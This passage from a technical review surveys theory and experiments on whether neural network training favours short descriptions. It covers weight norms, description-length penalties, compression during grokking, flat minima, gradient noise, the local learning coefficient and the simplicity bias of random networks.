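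The limiting formula gives around 52,000 non-zero weights for a program of about a million bits. The matrix dimensions in Musat's proof give closer to 390,000, so the formula becomes accurate only for extremely long programs.

The translation from networks to programs works for any network of this type, so a sufficiently small norm does guarantee a short description. In practice the guarantee is very weak because δ is tiny. The smallest positive number in a common 16-bit format is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and a single weight of 0.02 has the same squared norm as more than 100 billion weights of that size. The theorem gives a tight bound on description length only if most weights are close to δ, so that the norm can fall only if weights are deleted. In a typical trained network, the norm can fall a great deal as the weights shrink, even if none are deleted.

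Looping also matters because a program can repeat a step a thousand times without getting longer, and a looped network can do so without extra weights. An ordinary transformer passes through each layer once per token, so it needs separate weights for successive steps unless it writes out intermediate results and reads them back. Musat expects the theorem to hold for most looped architectures that can run any program, and counts transformers that write out a chain of thought as looped. The theorem is therefore more relevant to a model's written reasoning than to the computation inside a single pass.

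Even for looped networks, the theorem describes the smallest possible norm, not the outcome of training, and Musat acknowledges that the main results leave out training dynamics. No training method could reliably find that minimum, because that would make it possible to estimate Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can do in general. An earlier version of the paper also claimed that random small weights favor short programs, but the revised version reports partly negative results on this question.

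Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, proves a weaker link for residual networks, which run once and have real-valued weights. The norm is a weighted sum of the weights' absolute values, in which a weight counts for more if it affects the output more. Pruning can reduce a network with norm R to about R²/ε² connections while changing the output by at most ε, so a small norm implies a small circuit. Minimizing the norm guarantees a circuit no larger than roughly the square of the smallest possible size, so if 1,000 operations would be enough, the circuit could have up to about a million.

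Circuit size counts operations, so a short program that runs for a long time still needs a large circuit. Jacot's norm also depends on both how easy a function is to compute and how smooth it is, and Jacot describes these properties as essentially "orthogonal" in high dimensions. A step function, for example, is easy to compute but not smooth. This difference is close to the commenter's distinction, and it suggests that a small norm partly reflects smoothness even in a theorem designed to connect norms with computation.

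### Perfect solutions that norm penalties lose

Abudy and colleagues compared norm penalties with a direct penalty on description length. They trained small recurrent networks to predict the next symbol in strings from six artificial languages. These networks read a string one symbol at a time and carry a state forward. They started from "golden" networks that already gave essentially the correct probabilities, so the experiments tested whether each penalty would preserve a good solution rather than find one.

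The description-length penalty was the number of bits needed to encode the network plus the number needed to encode the training data with the network's help. The encoding stored each weight as a fraction, so a weight of 0.1 (1/10) takes fewer bits than a weight of 0.02234 (1,117/50,000), even though 0.02234 is smaller.

This penalty has no usable gradient, so Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones that score best. In the first experiment, the algorithm could change both the weights and the architecture. The table shows the percentage by which the final test loss exceeded its theoretical optimum. Networks without a penalty could grow to at most three times the golden network's encoded size.

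| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then equally many b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Equal runs of a's, b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Balanced parentheses | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Balanced parentheses and brackets | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums of ones | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

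The L2 penalty did worse than L1 on every language. For parentheses and brackets, L2 increased the encoded size from 579 to 2,248 bits, while the description-length penalty reduced it to 327 bits but slightly lowered accuracy. When the algorithm could change only the weights, L2 matched the description-length penalty on the first two languages but was 11.2 percent above the optimum on parentheses and brackets and 39.3 percent above it on the English fragment.

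A norm penalty can damage an exact algorithm such as counting. A recurrent network can keep a count by multiplying its state by exactly 1 at each step. An L2 penalty is lower if that weight is slightly smaller, but at 0.99 only 37 percent of the count would remain after 100 steps. A description-length penalty would not create this pressure, because the number 1 has a very short code.

The comparison favored the description-length penalty in some ways. Earlier searches with such a penalty had produced at least three of the golden networks, and a genetic algorithm is very different from ordinary training. Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent, without the description-length penalty, on the three languages whose golden networks allowed it. L2 left the test loss 0.3, 2.1 and 4.4 percent above the optimum, compared with 0.2, 0.1 and 1.0 percent without any penalty. These gaps are smaller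 than most of those in the first experiment, but L2 still did worse than no penalty on all three languages.

Gradient descent increased the encoded size of the parentheses network from 148 to about 4,900 bits, with or without L2. Much of this increase probably comes from the encoding scheme, since almost any gradient step turns a simple fraction into one that takes more bits to encode. The result still shows that L2 does not push the weights back toward simple fractions.

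In modular addition, by contrast, weight decay helped networks reach a general rule. The two results are compatible if the rotation algorithm needs a smaller norm than the memorized table, and exact counting needs particular weights that a norm penalty disturbs. If so, a norm penalty favors an algorithm only when it can be implemented with a small norm, however short its description is.

### Complexity during grokking

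Two groups have measured whether networks become simpler as they grok. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, estimate how many different linear functions a network uses across its inputs. They take two examples, move in a straight line from one to the other in the network's first hidden layer, and measure how straight the path of the outputs is. From the results for all pairs, they calculate the effective number of groups within which the network behaves linearly, which they call the linear mapping number.

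The linear mapping number decreased as three-layer networks went from memorizing to generalizing on each of three tasks: addition modulo 31, combining permutations of four objects, and comparing two five-bit strings bit by bit. It had a nearly linear relationship with test loss, while the L2 norm's relationship with test loss was more complicated. It is also unaffected by some changes that alter the norm. For example, a purely linear network has a linear mapping number of 1 whatever the size of its weights.

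On the bit-comparison task, the linear mapping number rose from about 15 to about 20 after the network had generalized, then fell again. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between treating the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) alike, which requires three cases for each of the five bits, and treating them separately, which requires four. They did not examine the network's mechanism to check this explanation. The weight norm showed no sign of the proposed switch. The linear mapping number is also not a description length, since a regular zigzag with a thousand teeth has many linear pieces but a short formula.

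DeMoss and colleagues came closer to measuring description length by compressing the networks. They rounded the weights and replaced matrices with low-rank approximations, as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set amount. They then compressed the result with a standard file-compression program. When they compressed the original weights directly, the file size barely changed during training, because most of it came from random detail left by initialization and training. Removing that detail made the files 30 to 40 times smaller.

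For four arithmetic operations modulo 113, this measure rose while the networks memorized and fell as they generalized. Networks without regularization stayed complex and did not generalize. The pattern held for several limits on the change in loss. The main results used a limit of 1, which is large given that guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.7.

These measurements support the claim that grokking networks become more compressible, but give less support to the claim that weight decay alone is responsible. The main runs combined weight decay with random noise added to the weights and a penalty on the effective rank of the weight matrices. The noise makes rounding less harmful and the rank penalty makes low-rank approximation easier, so the training directly encouraged the kinds of compression that DeMoss and colleagues measured. Networks trained with weight decay alone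 ended up less compressible than those in the main runs. Under weight decay, a simpler measure that only rounded the weights also did not show the rise and fall for addition and subtraction. DeMoss and colleagues conclude that networks with small weights can still store information in fine detail. Noise prevents this by blurring any detail smaller than the noise itself, which is also why flat minima might favor short descriptions.

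## Do flat minima and gradient noise push networks toward short descriptions?

A flat minimum is a solution at which small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Its weights can be written with fewer digits, so a preference for flat minima would be a preference for short descriptions, at least in one sense. Noise from small training batches can create this preference even without weight decay or a shortage of parameters, but the noise sometimes favors sharper solutions. There is little evidence that it selects reusable algorithms.

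### The cost of a noisy weight

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, consider a box around the trained weights within which the network's outputs hardly change. A sender can transmit each weight by repeatedly halving the interval of its possible values, using one bit each time to record which half contains the weight, until the interval fits inside the box. If the box extends a distance Δ_i on each side of weight i, sending the whole network takes about −Σ log₂ Δ_i bits plus a constant. Making the box ten times wider along one weight's axis saves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

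Hinton and van Camp had already turned this idea into a penalty in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). Like the description-length penalty of Abudy and colleagues, it counts the bits for the weights plus the bits for correcting the network's training errors. If a code rounds every weight to the same fine grid and assumes a fixed normal distribution around zero, the number of bits for the weights is a constant plus a multiple of their squared norm, which gives ordinary weight decay. This approach fixes the widths of the assumed distributions in advance, and Hinton and van Camp call it crude. They see a more serious weakness in giving every weight the same precision, which wastes bits even with a more flexible distribution, because rough values for some weights may hardly affect the predictions.

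Their alternative replaces each weight with a normal distribution Q, whose width shows how much noise the weight tolerates. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a prior distribution P. The "bits-back" argument then gives the cost of a noisy weight:

1. The sender uses a supply of random bits to draw a precise value w from Q. This uses −log t − log Q(w) bits, where t is a tiny rounding width.
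2. The sender transmits w with a code based on P, which costs −log t − log P(w) bits, and then transmits the network's errors.
3. The receiver now knows the correct outputs, reruns the training algorithm, recovers Q and works out which random bits the sender used. Those bits have also reached the receiver, so they count as a refund.

The net cost is log(Q(w)/P(w)). Its average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, ∫ Q(w) log(Q(w)/P(w)) dw. If Q has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and P has mean 0 and standard deviation s, the cost in bits is

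[ln(s/σ) + (σ² − s² + μ²)/(2s²)] / ln 2

For s = 1, this gives the following costs.

| Mean weight μ | Tolerated noise σ | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 6.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 5.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.79 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Halving the weight saves only 0.14 bits, while tolerating ten times as much noise saves 3.3 bits. If the network doesn't use a weight, its noise can be as wide as the prior, and the weight adds no bits to the description. Noise also increases the network's errors, so the best code balances the bits needed to describe the weights against those needed to correct the errors.

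*Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the argument to Wallace in 1990 and shows that the same quantity is the objective of a common approximate method for Bayesian learning. The quantity also appears in PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that a flat minimum tightens such a bound because the weights can vary widely while the expected loss stays low.

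### Flat minima with large weights

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built an algorithm that explicitly searches for a large box, and in one experiment it found a solution that weight decay would discourage. The task was to decide whether a point lay to the right or left of a line, with noisy coordinates and some wrong labels. A network with 20 hidden units used only one after training, with a weight of 30 or −30 from the relevant input. That weight alone adds 900 to the network's squared norm. Across ten networks, the test error was at most 0.25 percentage points above the best achievable rate, compared with 1.10 to 1.37 points for ordinary training.

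The description got shorter because the search removed unneeded units, even though one weight became very large. The search also encouraged outputs to share hidden units by making all outputs equally sensitive to the weights that feed those units. But the algorithm used an explicit penalty that ordinary training lacks, so any preference for flat minima in ordinary training must have another source.

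### Noise from small batches

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, found that networks trained on large batches generalized worse and tended to end in sharp minima, while small batches consistently led to flat ones. They attributed the difference to gradient noise. A batch is a random sample of the data, so its gradient differs from the full dataset's gradient, and the difference is larger for smaller batches. This noise can carry a network out of a sharp minimum more easily than out of a flat one.

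A model with one weight shows the role of the learning rate α and the batch size B. Let the loss be ½hθ², where h is the curvature, and let each batch add a random error of variance s²/B to the gradient. The weight then keeps moving around the minimum, and if αh is small, the average extra loss is about

αs²/(4B)

The extra loss depends on the ratio α/B, but not on the curvature if the noise has the same strength everywhere. In that case, a flat valley has an advantage only because it is larger, so a random walk spends more time there. If the noise variance is instead proportional to the curvature, the extra loss is too, so it is higher in sharp valleys.

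*Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) makes an assumption of this kind about gradient noise and curvature. In its experiments, a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size led to wider minima and better generalization, and changing both by the same factor made little difference. However, *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* (Luo and Wang, 2020) concludes that the theoretical relationship may not hold outside the assumed special case.

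A simpler explanation for the poor results with large batches is that they mean fewer updates for a fixed number of passes through the data, as the title of *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) suggests. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later experiments traced the gap between large and small batches to the number of updates and closed it completely by adjusting that number.

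The learning rate also limits sharpness directly. In the one-weight model, gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − αh at each step, so the weight diverges if h exceeds 2/α. This limit rules out minima that are too sharp, but it doesn't push training toward the flattest of those that remain. Sharpness often rises during training until it is close to 2/α, a regime researchers call the edge of stability.

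### When noise favors sharper solutions

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that SGD has no built-in preference for flatness. They build on earlier work showing that SGD approximately minimizes

L(θ) + (α/4)·E‖∇L_B(θ)‖²

where L is the loss on all the training data, L_B is the loss on a random batch, and E is the average over batches. Among solutions with equal loss, SGD therefore prefers those whose batch gradients fluctuate least.

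They solve this problem exactly for deep linear networks trained on noisy labels. These networks multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row. SGD reaches the flattest solution only if the label noise is equally strong in every output direction. Suppose a two-layer network has to copy two inputs with equal variance to two outputs. If the label noise has 100 times more variance on one output than on the other, their formula gives a solution 2.3 times as sharp as the flattest one. With a ratio of 10,000, it is 18 times as sharp. Xu and colleagues also found that uneven label noise led to sharper solutions in nonlinear networks, including transformers.

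The added term disappears when a network has memorized its training set perfectly under a squared-error loss, because every batch gradient is then zero. Small batches then create no pressure to find a better solution. A language model keeps making errors on its training text, so its gradient noise persists. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which strong noise tends to lead to wide basins and weak noise to deeper ones with lower loss. Pretraining usually lowers the learning rate toward the end, which would trade some flatness for a better fit.

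### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows that the same function can look flat or sharp. Scaling one layer of a ReLU network up and the next one down by the same factor changes the curvature of the loss but leaves every output unchanged. For example, the loss ½(uv − 1)² is minimized wherever uv = 1, and its total curvature there is u² + v². This is 2 at u = v = 1 and about 100 at u = 10 and v = 0.1, although the output is the same.

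Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make any minimum with nonzero curvature arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes. The volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't distinguish minima either, because the region includes all the rescaled versions and is infinite for every minimum.

Rescaling is less of a problem for the coding argument than for measures of curvature. Moving from u = v = 1 to u = 10 and v = 0.1 lets u tolerate ten times as much error and v only a tenth as much, so the total number of bits needed for precision stays the same. Dinh and colleagues similarly point out that the Kullback-Leibler divergence does not depend on how one parameterizes the network, while flatness does. Weight decay also removes the ambiguity in this example, because the total curvature equals the squared norm of the weights, so reducing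 the norm moves them to the flattest version, u = v = 1.

Other researchers have corrected the measure by using adaptive sharpness, the largest rise in loss when each weight can change by at most a fixed fraction of its own size. Adaptive sharpness is the same for both versions, but it still depends on the size of the logits. Once a classifier gets every training example right, enlarging all its logits makes the cross-entropy loss flatter, even if the network has only memorized the answers. A network can therefore become flatter as its weight norm grows.

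### Sharpness and generalization

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness correlates with generalization in modern networks, with and without a correction for logit size. Earlier studies had found strong correlations, but mostly in small image classifiers. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Across the paper's experiments, sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalization. In several cases, the sharper models did better on data that differed from the training data.

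*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that networks on synthetic tasks can generalize perfectly whether their minima are sharp or flat, and that weight decay and other regularizers often lead to sharper minima, sometimes with better generalization. This makes it hard to treat weight decay and the pressure toward flat minima as two versions of the same thing.

The best recent evidence for flatness comes from Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. They measured relative flatness, which multiplies the curvature of the last layers by the size of the weights to remove the effect of rescaling. In a transformer learning modular arithmetic, the solution stayed sharp during memorization and became flat only when the network began to generalize. Adding a penalty that pushed networks away from flat solutions delayed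 generalization in image classifiers and in language models fine-tuned on a sentiment task.

The penalty experiment is better causal evidence than a correlation, but the penalty may also have slowed learning in other ways. A delay doesn't show that flatness is necessary, and Han and colleagues call it only "potentially necessary". They add that a flat solution generalizes only if its features represent the wider data well. Their grokking runs also used a weight decay of 1, so the flat solution may have resulted from weight decay selecting the general rule.

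### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models in which many weight settings give the same function, avoids the rescaling problem by measuring how quickly the low-loss region shrinks. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, m is a whole number that matters less, and λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss curves upward in all d directions, the volume shrinks like ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. If changing some weights doesn't affect the loss, λ is smaller, and 2λ acts as a count of effective parameters. In the example with u and v, λ is 1/2 at every solution, because only the product matters.

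Specifying a point in the region takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. If a network has 1,000 weights and we lower ε, the permitted rise in loss, by a factor of 100, specifying a point takes about 3,320 more bits if every weight affects the loss, but only about 332 more if 100 of them do. The number of free directions determines how fast the total grows as ε shrinks, and the curvature adds only a constant.

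A Bayesian learner with n examples prefers solutions with a low value of nL + λ log n. If two solutions fit equally well and their values of λ differ by 2, the simpler one is about a million times as probable at n = 1,000. This preference doesn't require scarce parameters or weight decay, but it does require a prior over the weights. SGD only approximates a Bayesian learner, so it may take a very long time to reach the preferred solution, or never reach it.

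Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, apply the theory to two-layer networks that learn modular addition. They describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a high coefficient to a generalizing one with a lower coefficient. For addition modulo 97, each distinct neuron typically adds 145 to the coefficient λ in their formula, so a solution that needs fewer distinct neurons is simpler. The estimated coefficient also tracked the start of generalization. But they treat which solution the theory favors and when SGD reaches it as separate questions, and their training loss included weight decay, so the results don't show that a low coefficient causes grokking.

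### Measurements in language models

Researchers can't calculate λ exactly for a large transformer, so they estimate it with a random walk. They start from the trained weights w\* and take noisy gradient steps, with a spring-like term that keeps the walk nearby. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ·(average loss during the walk − loss at w\*)

where β controls how strongly the loss holds the walk in place. Each direction in which the loss curves upward adds about 1/(2nβ) to the average loss, and so about 1/2 to the estimate. A direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

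In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove that when a model can represent the true distribution exactly, there is a code for the data whose excess length is about λ log n. They also compared estimates of λ with actual compression in Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5, which makes perplexity about 65 percent higher. Over much of training, the precision a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated λ, with an R² of 0.98. They warn that the estimates are sensitive to the settings of the random walk and probably differ from the true values.

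The coefficient rose during training, so later checkpoints were less compressible. Pretraining therefore seems to add information to the weights overall, unlike grokking, where networks simplify late in training. Some compression pressure may still have limited the increase, but comparing checkpoints of existing models can't show this.

Description length under this code also depends on the architecture, because the functions that occupy the most volume in weight space get the shortest descriptions. A function with a short description for a transformer may still require a long program.

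### Robust weights and reused weights

The earlier example with one shared feature and N private features shows why a robust solution need not reuse features. In the linear version with a squared-error loss, the curvature is the same at every point, so the lookup table and the general rule are equally flat and have the same local learning coefficient. Hinton and van Camp's code still gives the rule a shorter description, but only because the table has more large weights, which weight decay already penalizes.

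Now let each connection be a product of two weights, so that the output for example i is uv + u_i·v_i and the target is 1. The table sets all the private weights u_i and v_i to 1 and the shared weights u and v to 0, while the rule sets the shared weights to 1 and the private weights to 0. The values below use the average loss over the N examples.

| Measure | Lookup table | General rule |
|---|---|---|
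| Squared norm | 2N | 2 |
| Total curvature | 2 | 2 |
| Largest curvature in any direction | 2/N | 2 |

The rule has a much smaller norm than the table, but the total curvature is the same for both. The rule's curvature in its steepest direction is N times the table's, because every example depends on the same two weights. Gradient noise doesn't favor the rule either, because when the labels contain random errors, the fluctuation term of Xu and colleagues is proportional to the total curvature here.

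In a real network, memorized examples have to share weights, so flatness may favor the general rule more than it does in this example. However, *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) reports evidence against this from modular addition. It examines datasets near the boundary between memorization and generalization, where both kinds of solution can exist. Small learning rates kept the network at the general solution, while large ones led to a solution that didn't generalize but did better on the training objective.

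Nanda and colleagues' networks also grokked without gradient noise, since they trained on the full dataset at every step, but they did not grok without weight decay. Gradient noise may still help explain why other networks grokked without weight decay. Testing this would require varying the batch size with weight decay off and the number of updates fixed.

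## Are most parameter settings of a large network already simple functions?

In the small networks where researchers have measured this, random weights give a simple function about as often as a complex one, so most parameter settings do not give especially simple functions. But complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, so a typical simple function takes up far more of weight space than a typical complex one. This preference for simple functions exists before training begins, and it could favor general rules without weight decay or a shortage of parameters. It differs from a preference for flat minima because it depends on all the weight settings that give the same function, wherever they are in weight space.

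### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, define the parameter-function map M, which takes each setting θ of the weights to the function the network computes. To count functions, they fix a list of inputs and record the network's label for each one. Two weight settings that give the same labels on every input in the list are treated as computing the same function.

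The prior probability of a function f is the probability that random weights give f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] P_par(θ) dθ

Here P_par is the distribution of the random weights, usually similar to the initialization distribution, and 1[…] equals 1 if the weights θ produce the function f and 0 otherwise.

Even a single neuron can have an uneven prior over functions. Suppose it outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise, where x is 0 or 1, and w and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution around zero. The output depends on x only if w has the opposite sign to b and is larger in size. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, so the probability of both is 1/4. The two functions that depend on x, copying it and reversing it, therefore have probability 1/8 each, while "always 0" and "always 1" have 3/8 each.

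### Why common functions must be simple

The theoretical argument comes from algorithmic information theory. If someone types random bits into a universal computer, any particular n-bit program has probability 2^(−n), so outputs with short programs appear most often. The probability of an output x is 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor, where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

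A neural network is not a universal computer. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derive a weaker result for ordinary maps from inputs to outputs:

1. Given the map and the size of its input space, a short program can try every input and work out the probability P(x) of each output.
2. The program can then assign each output a code word of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits, so that common outputs get short ones. An output with a probability of 1 in 1,000 gets about 11 bits.
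3. The code word and the program together describe x, so the shortest description of x, given the map, is at most −log₂ P(x) bits plus a constant.
4. If the map itself has a short description, K(x) has nearly the same limit, which means that P(x) is at most about 2^(−K(x)) times a constant.

For a neural network, the "input" to this map is a weight setting and the "output" is a function. The architecture specifies the map in relatively few bits. Because K is uncomputable, researchers replace it with an approximate measure K̃ based on file compression, and the bound becomes

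P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. Dingle and colleagues estimate the slope a by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs by the largest value of K̃.

This is only an upper bound. It rules out functions that are both complex and common, but a simple function can still be rare. For example, a single two-input neuron of the type above can't compute "exactly one input is 1" with any choice of weights, although that rule is very short. A program that searches through many plans can also be short, but a network with a fixed number of layers may not have enough steps to run it. The bound therefore can't show that random weights are likely to implement search. It also doesn't prove any bias toward simple functions, since it holds even if all functions are equally probable.

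Dingle and colleagues expect randomly sampled inputs to give outputs close to the bound, even if many other outputs fall far below it. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* supports this with the finding that outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Few inputs are simple, so these outputs have limited total probability.

Carlsmith suspects that the bound is close to vacuous. Given a probability distribution, likely outputs have short codes by construction, so the result might show only that probable functions are probable. He adds that he has not investigated these results in depth. His objection applies to the code words, which exist for any map, but the bound also requires the map to be simple, which is a real restriction.

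Dingle and colleagues show that a map can strongly favor some outputs without favoring simple ones. Their map multiplies 32 input bits by a random matrix of 1s and −1s and keeps only whether each result is negative. More than half of the inputs led to fewer than 0.1 percent of the outputs, yet an output's probability was unrelated to its complexity. The matrix takes 1,024 bits to specify and an output only 32, so an output that is easy to describe given the matrix may still be complex without it. When they built the matrix from one simple repeating row instead, simple outputs became more common.

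### Random networks with seven inputs

Carlsmith finds the experiments more substantive than the bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network of about 2,000 parameters, with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each and one binary output. With 128 possible inputs, there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can represent almost all of them.

They drew up to 10 billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one appeared in roughly 1 percent of draws. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. If the 1/(89r) pattern holds for all functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although the sample could show only about the top ten of those orders.

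To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts the distinct patterns a compression algorithm finds as it reads the string. The complexity is 7 bits (log₂ 128) times the average count from reading the string forward and backward. Every high-probability function had low complexity. Changing the distribution of the random weights made very little difference.

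*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) adds up the probability that random weights give a function at each level of complexity. With each extra bit of complexity, the number of functions roughly doubles and the probability of each one roughly halves. These effects cancel, so random weights are about equally likely to give a function at any level. Choosing uniformly among all functions would instead almost always give one near the maximum complexity.

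The cancellation depends on how quickly a function's probability falls with its complexity, and even a slightly weaker preference for simplicity can leave complex functions with most of the total probability. If each extra bit divided the probability by 2^0.9 instead of 2, functions of 120 bits would have about 1,000 times as much total probability as functions of 20 bits.

A flat prior is enough for good generalization because the training data eliminate most of the complex functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate the probability of ending at complexity K after fitting m examples as proportional to

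P(K)·(1 − ε(K))^m

where P(K) is the total prior probability at that level and ε(K) is the error of the best functions there. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 5 percent of all inputs has about a 4 percent chance of fitting them all. For a function that is wrong on half the inputs, the chance is 2^(−64).

They also tested whether limited capacity matters by discarding every learned function above a chosen complexity. Raising this limit beyond the target function's complexity barely affected networks with the strong bias, but it steadily increased the error of a learner that chose uniformly among functions that fit the data. A strong enough prior can therefore substitute for limited capacity.

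### Weakening the bias

A correlation between simplicity and generalization could come from some other property of networks, so Mingard and colleagues tested the prior more directly by weakening it. In ReLU networks, the scale of the starting weights has almost no effect on the preference for simple functions, so they used a network with 10 layers of 40 neurons and tanh, an S-shaped activation function. Raising the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1 to 8 pushed this network into a chaotic regime and weakened its preference for simple functions.

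At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But this preference was too weak to offset the growing number of complex functions, so random weights mostly gave complex ones.

They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starts, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the network with larger starting weights generalized much worse. It usually found functions more complex than the target, while the other network usually found simpler ones. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

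Larger starting weights can also change how training proceeds, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the prior caused the difference. The formula for P(K) provides better evidence, because it doesn't include the optimizer but still predicted the main features of the results for both networks and several training set sizes. On the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger starting weights and more layers also worsened generalization in tanh networks. Those networks were too large to apply the formula to, so the evidence there is only a similar pattern.

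### Trained networks and random sampling

If training mostly finds functions in proportion to their share of weight space, the prior explains most of the bias of a trained network. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compare two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S. One is the probability P_SGD(f|S) that training ends at f. The other is the probability of f among random networks that happen to fit S:

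P_B(f|S) = P(f)/P(S)

where P(S) is the share of random networks that fit the training set.

To estimate the first probability, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts, stopping most of them at the first epoch with perfect training accuracy. They recorded each network's labels on a test set as a string of 0s and 1s and counted how often each string appeared.

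Estimating the second probability by random sampling would take far too long, so they used Gaussian processes. When a network is very wide and its weights are random, its outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, which researchers can calculate from the architecture. With squared-error loss, they could condition this distribution on the training data and then sample labels for the test set. With cross-entropy, they needed a further approximation and calculated probabilities only for functions that training had already found.

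The two probabilities correlated closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on images, film reviews and radar data. This also held for Adam and other variants of SGD. The Bayesian probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly found functions from the tiny group with the highest probabilities. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD is not the main source of the bias toward simple functions, though optimizer and batch size had smaller effects.

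The comparison has limited relevance to weight decay, because most runs stopped as soon as they fitted the data, whereas in grokking weight decay has much of its effect after that point. The Gaussian process also leaves out feature learning, which the rotation algorithm for modular addition depends on.

### Finding networks by guessing

Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly by removing the optimizer. They drew random weights and kept only the networks that fitted the training data, a procedure they named Guess and Check. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that these networks generalized to test data. It also reports that the result holds with a different loss function but disappears with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. The preference therefore seems to come from how the architecture turns weights into functions, not from the loss.

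Guessing works only for tiny training sets. As *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) explains, a random function labels n examples from two classes correctly with probability 1/2^n. That is about one in a million for 20 examples and one in a trillion for 40. A network whose prior suits the task needs fewer guesses, but the number can still become impractical long before the dataset reaches a realistic size.

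Later tests gave conflicting results on whether random sampling is enough to find networks that generalize. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that in one set of experiments, randomly sampled networks with no training errors generalized poorly, while estimates based on molecular dynamics, a method from physics, supported the hypothesis that solutions that generalize well fill most of the low-loss region. The two sets of experiments used training sets of different sizes.

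Pakman and colleagues studied sizes in between, using binary networks and a sampling method that estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Gradient-based training outperformed random sampling, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. Training therefore seems to add a useful bias on small datasets, but the prior explains more of the result as the amount of data increases.

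### How far the results reach

The preference for simplicity depends on the architecture. In tanh networks it weakens as depth and weight scale increase, while in ReLU networks weight scale has little effect. None of these experiments measured the prior of a large language model. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in such models comes from optimizer biases beyond the simplicity bias present at initialization, although the initial bias may also matter.

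The complexity measures are coarse. A Lempel-Ziv measure assigns high complexity to the digits of π, although a short program can print them. For image classifiers, Valle Pérez et al. and later Mingard et al. used the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed among the inputs. This ratio is closer to a measure of smoothness than of program length, so the image results support a preference for short programs less strongly than the Boolean function results do.

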